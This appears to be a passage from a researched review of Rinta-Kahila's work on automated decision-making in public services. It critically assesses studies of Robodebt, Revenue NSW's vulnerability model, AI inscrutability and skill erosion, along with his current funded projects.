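Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors present their mechanisms as general ones that other researchers can use to study automated decisions elsewhere. That is a reasonable hope, but one case cannot confirm that the mechanisms apply more widely. Robodebt combined a faulty formula, a political campaign against fraud, the removal of human checks and a reversed burden of proof, so researchers cannot tell from this case alone how much harm each would have done by itself. A good test would be to study a programme with the same politics but working human checks, or one with a similar formula that managers stopped early.

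Gregor mentioned one such contrast, a child protection agency in New Zealand where outcomes were better on balance with an algorithm than without one. Staff there could overrule the algorithm in individual cases. This fits the study's argument that human oversight matters, but the two services differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence.

Robodebt was also rule-based, so anyone who knew the rule could work through an example by hand and find the mistake. Recipients could not understand their debts because Centrelink had not explained its calculations to them. The case therefore has little bearing on AI models whose workings even their developers cannot fully explain. It is more useful as evidence of what can happen when an agency hands decisions to software of any kind and removes the people who used to check them.

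### Lessons for managers

In the University of Queensland article, Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors advise managers not to treat automated decisions as a "silver bullet". They recommend testing an algorithm's accuracy before release and regularly afterwards, considering the setting in which people will use it, and paying attention to signs of problems. They also advise managers to use technology to support expert staff instead of replacing their judgement, and to teach those staff about the technology and fairness in algorithms.

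The teaching case leaves the conclusions to students. They treat Centrelink as a sociotechnical system, trace how its parts changed, and explain why the government kept a system it knew to be flawed and why society took so long to stop it. They then recommend measures that would have prevented the harm. The authors offer one guiding principle, that a change to one part of an organisation calls for matching changes in the others. Centrelink automated the calculation but did not prepare its staff for the calls that followed, and one customer-service officer first heard about the scheme on television.

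This advice would help a manager who wants to know whether a system works. It would have helped less at Robodebt's start, when the people preparing the Cabinet proposal left out the existing warning. Better testing would only have given them another warning to ignore. That problem calls for outside scrutiny. The Standard reported that Holmes recommended a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) argue in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that the best protection is a strong culture of ethics and systems of accountability within institutions.

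Rinta-Kahila's public comments have been blunter than his papers. In the University of Queensland article, he said that the way the government collected the debts "resembled extortion", because it scared people into paying. In December 2022, while the commission was holding hearings, he told Context for its article *Australian Robodebt scandal shows the risk of rule by algorithm* that automated welfare schemes were "inherently problematic". He said that no algorithm, however sophisticated, could address human issues as sensitive as welfare. That goes further than his evidence, because Robodebt used a crude formula and so cannot show how a good one would have performed. He also said that he was not against using AI to make such services more efficient, as long as people supervised it and could step in.

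## Research on AI in public services and current projects

While studying Robodebt, Rinta-Kahila also wrote advice for public agencies on using AI well. He wrote it with his Queensland colleagues and staff of the SAP Institute for Digital Government, the software company's unit for research on how governments use technology.

### The SAP reports

The first report, *Delivering AI programs in the public sector* (2020), is a general guide for government leaders. The University of Queensland also lists a 2021 report on explaining AI decisions and a 2022 report on building an agency's ability to use AI.

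SAP's *Government has yet to fully capitalise on AI*, a summary of the 2020 report, groups the obstacles into resources, process, explainability and culture. Resources are a problem because leaders want proof that a project works before they fund it, and the team cannot produce that proof without funds. Agencies also keep their data in separate, ageing systems. One agency got around the limits on sharing data by hiring an outside developer, who trained the model on payment records instead of sensitive personal data.

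The advice on process is to have data scientists work alongside staff who know the job, and to leave final decisions to people. To make a system easier to explain, one agency gave staff a display of each customer's history that highlighted risky payment behaviour. Another left out demographic data to reduce bias. The cultural problem is distrust. Employees may come to trust AI once it has taken over some of their dull tasks, but citizens are harder to persuade, partly because they cannot switch to another government's services.

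Most of this advice is sensible, but it is based on examples of what agencies did, not on comparisons of agencies that did and did not follow it. One of its premises, that algorithms outperform people only at processing huge datasets, is out of date. The case for human oversight does not depend on that premise, because someone still has to be accountable for a decision about a citizen.

SAP paid for the second stage of the research, in 2021 and 2022, and its employees co-wrote all three reports. SAP's summary of the 2020 report does not identify who paid for the first stage. It treats slow adoption as the problem to solve, so it is more useful to an agency that has already decided to use AI than to one considering whether to. SAP still works with UQ as an industry partner in a research alliance on enterprise AI that includes four other Australian universities, according to SAP's *From Proof-of-Concept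 to Production*.

### Inscrutability in three AI projects

The academic article *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2025) is also about explainability. It is based on a study of three organisations that were developing AI systems to support their staff. *Inscrutability* is the difficulty of understanding how an AI model reaches its outputs. The difficulty is partly technical, because even developers cannot always trace how a complex model gets from its inputs to its outputs. It is also partly social, because a model that is clear to the data scientist who built it may be inscrutable to the nurse who uses it, and an explanation that satisfies a developer may mean nothing to other people.

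Two of the organisations were Australian public agencies. A state tax office had a vendor train a model on about 200 million records of nearly 100,000 taxpayers to find people who were likely to fall behind on their land tax. A state health department built a system to warn emergency nurses when a waiting patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The third organisation, an American conglomerate, had to check the written safety policies of about 80,000 new contractors a year. The researchers held 15 interviews with 11 people between 2019 and 2022 and examined screenshots, videos and other material.

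They adapted an older model of the gaps between a decision-support system, its user and reality. Their version has four elements: the data scientists, the domain experts (people who know the work, such as nurses or tax officers), the AI model, and reality. Any two can fail to match, which makes six possible gaps. For example, a nurse may not understand the AI model, or the AI model may not represent sepsis accurately.

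The researchers found that the organisations narrowed these gaps in three ways. The first was to develop a shared understanding. Tax officers explained each step of debt collection to the data scientists, who explained that a 90% risk score was not a certainty and that the office should not send letters based on it without human input. Someone who understood both sides often helped, such as the clinical director in the hospital project.

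The second was to discover things that the experts had missed. The tax office learned that many people who paid late had been on interest-free payment plans in earlier years and thought they still were. Hospital staff had treated a pulse above 120 as a sign of sepsis and one of 119 as safe, but the data showed that such cut-offs were too crude. At the conglomerate, an early version of the tool caught mistakes by the compliance manager who had written the assessment criteria.

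The third was to change how people worked. The tax office began to email people under 35 instead of posting letters to addresses that were often out of date, and more of them paid on time. In its plans, the health department assumed that nurses regularly walked round the waiting area to check on patients. The developers had to rethink how the system would fit in when they found that the nurses were too busy to do this.

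The teams also had to weigh accuracy against explainability. The tax team combined a neural network, which even its data scientist could not fully explain, with a random forest, a model made up of many decision trees that is easier to inspect. The forest let them show staff which factors mattered most. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues take this as evidence that an organisation need not give up performance to get explanations. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because explaining the forest does not explain the neural network, so staff saw reasons for only part of each prediction.

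More generally, people's judgments and a model's outputs can come to match without either being right. In the tax case, the office had an outside check because it could see whether people paid. In the contractor case, the main evidence is that the compliance manager accepted the tool's corrections and that reviews became more consistent. This evidence has some value, but the article has no accident figures to show that the new assessments made work safer.

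The researchers interviewed mostly developers and managers, and no triage nurses, taxpayers or contractors. The sepsis system had only been piloted, and they acknowledge that the long-term effects are unknown. The accountants at AccComp rarely opened their program's explanations, and nobody yet knows whether the tax officers will keep reading theirs once the system has been right for a few years. The findings apply mainly to organisations with a say in how their system is built. An agency that buys a ready-made chatbot may have little influence over how well its answers can be explained.

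The tax project closely resembles one in SAP's summary. Both involved an outside developer, payment data and a display of the customer's history, so the two lines of work probably share some material.

### Trustworthy AI at Revenue NSW

Like Robodebt, the first successful government AI that Rinta-Kahila has studied in similar depth involves debt collection. *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) examines Revenue NSW, which collects taxes, fines and fees for the Australian state of New South Wales. Rinta-Kahila is the third of six authors. The team interviewed developers, agency leaders, regulators and the responsible minister, and checked the interviews against official reports, parliamentary transcripts and media coverage. The case was one of eight in a larger project with over 100 interviews.

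Revenue NSW can take overdue debts directly from a person's bank account by issuing a garnishee order. After the agency automated the process, the number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018. Only 2% of them succeeded. The software did not factor in whether people were in hardship, and complaints surged. The state Ombudsman found that the agency had the power to garnishee accounts but could not lawfully automate the whole process, because the law required a person to exercise judgement.

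In 2018 the agency introduced a machine-learning model to identify vulnerable people who should not be subject to garnishee orders. The model uses more than 20 attributes, such as age, address, type of offence and amount owed, to estimate how closely someone resembles customers the agency already knows are vulnerable. The agency removes likely matches from the garnishee list, and a case worker then contacts them and decides whether to offer an alternative to payment, such as a drug rehabilitation or education programme.

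Smith and colleagues identify six approaches that helped people trust the system:

- a purpose that benefits the customer
- "radical honesty" about problems
- input from different kinds of experts
- rigorous testing and monitoring
- human discretion over decisions
- agreement with the law and with the bodies that oversee the agency

Some of these measures had drawbacks. Leaders told the Ombudsman, legal aid lawyers and union delegates what had gone wrong, and one of them recalled that this lowered trust at first. The developers chose decision trees over neural networks, which tend to be more accurate, so they could explain each result. They kept one tested model in service while a second kept learning in the background, and switched only when the second was more accurate and still explainable enough. The agency also asked parliament to remove some of its powers, including the power to imprison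 people for unpaid fines.

Complaints about garnisheeing fell by 87% after the model was introduced. The Ombudsman credited the model and ended his investigation. His assessment is the study's best evidence because he was independent and had criticized the agency. The state government's award and its description of the project as an exemplar are weaker evidence. It is hard to know how much AI contributed to the fall, because other changes could also have reduced complaints. The agency had started leaving a minimum balance in people's accounts in 2016, introduced human oversight of garnisheeing in 2019, and offered new alternatives to payment.

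The model's reported accuracy of 96% is also hard to interpret. The agency had identified about 46,000 of its more than three million customers as vulnerable. If it measured accuracy across all its customers, a model that flagged nobody would have been right about 98% of the time. The number of vulnerable people the model misses matters more.

The article goes too far in saying that the design ensured no mistake by the model could disadvantage a customer. If the model wrongly flags someone as vulnerable, that person escapes a garnishee order. But a vulnerable person whom it misses stays on the list, and the agency may take money from their account. This can hurt them, even though they are no worse off than under the old system and the minimum balance and human checks offer some protection.

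The authors compare the case with Robodebt, which began at about the same time, and contrast the two agencies' aims, openness to criticism, use of human judgement and respect for the law. The two systems also had different jobs. Robodebt claimed money from people, while the Revenue NSW model spared people from collection, so it would have been easier to trust however the agency had built it. One participant said that a model to target garnishee orders would have been "a completely different story". Revenue NSW's own earlier system is a closer match for Robodebt, since it also pursued people automatically and broke the law by leaving out human judgement. Comparing Revenue NSW before and after 2018 holds more constant than comparing it with Centrelink.

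The researchers chose the case because it had gone well, so the study cannot show that the six approaches reliably produce trust. Other agencies may have done the same things and failed. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not contact citizens affected by the model, so they relied on complaints, media reports and people who represent the public. Complaints are a poor substitute for asking citizens, because vulnerable people may be afraid to complain or not know how. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure public trust directly and suggest surveys and focus groups.

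They also warn, citing Rinta-Kahila's work on skill erosion, that a human check can give a false sense of security if staff come to depend on the AI and stop using their own judgement. They add that Robodebt's defenders also claimed that people had discretion over its decisions, when staff had instructions to accept the calculations.

### Algorithmic incompetence

In the January 2026 conference paper *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Public Services*, Akbarighatar, Rinta-Kahila and Someh examine two public services that introduced algorithmic decision-making to help staff and citizens. Instead, it eroded skills that the staff needed, and many citizens had bad experiences as a result. The researchers call this *algorithmic incompetence*. The abstract does not formally define the term, but it evidently refers to service workers losing competence when an automated system takes over or reshapes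 their decisions, not to the algorithm itself being incompetent.

The idea is close to skill erosion but also covers the effect on citizens. A citizen with an unusual problem needs someone who can understand it at once. The authors draw on research into customer experience and how employees master their tasks, and conclude that agencies should protect staff competence when they design automated services.

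The abstract does not name the two cases. One may be SyRI, since the same three authors presented a paper on it in 2025, according to the University of Queensland. SyRI was a Dutch government risk-scoring system that the courts ruled unlawful for being opaque. Two cases of failure can show how staff lose competence, but not how often this happens or whether a better-designed system would have avoided it.

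The paper appeared in the 2026 track *Human Roles and Skills in AI-based Services* at the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences. Rinta-Kahila co-wrote the track's introduction with Virpi Tuunainen and Juho Lindman.

### Two funded projects

Rinta-Kahila's two current projects continue his work on lost skills and on harmful government systems. So far, the public information about both mainly describes plans.

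The University of Queensland project *Maintaining Human Expertise in an AI-driven World* runs from 2024 to 2028 and is funded by the Australian Research Council. Its stated aim is to find out how using AI shapes workers' skills. The project is meant to produce a new theory of skill erosion and guidelines for organisations that want to use AI without losing expertise they still need.

Its methods include case studies and action design research, in which researchers develop a solution with an organisation and study what happens when people use it. This research could test preventive measures, which the accounting study did not do, and show whether that study's model applies to systems that learn from data.

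The project description includes no results or names of participating organisations. Rinta-Kahila has published on related subjects since the project began. For example, the University of Queensland lists a 2025 article with Stefan Jooss and others on how AI affects the design of frontline service jobs, but does not link it to the project.

The second project, LeverageAI, grew out of the same concerns as the Robodebt study. The Research Council of Finland awarded him €744,203 for the project on 17 June 2025, and it runs until 2029. According to its funding record, the project aims to explain how harmful government AI systems come about and affect citizens and others. It also aims to explain how people can recognise and challenge the harm, which the record describes as a critical void in existing knowledge. Robodebt shows why this second aim matters, since the scheme continued despite years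 of successful appeals.

Rinta-Kahila plans to examine eight government AI systems in Europe and Australia. Neither the funding record nor Günsberg's announcement for Hanken includes the systems' names or any results. SyRI would be an obvious candidate, but the 2025 paper on it is not listed as part of the project.

With eight cases, he could check whether the mechanisms he found in Robodebt also appear under other governments and with other kinds of software. He told Günsberg that the cases would provide insights into "what went wrong", which suggests that all eight are failures. If so, the project could show what harmful systems have in common, but not whether harmless ones share those features. Including a system such as the one at Revenue NSW, or one that an agency corrected early, would make it easier to tell which features lead to harm.
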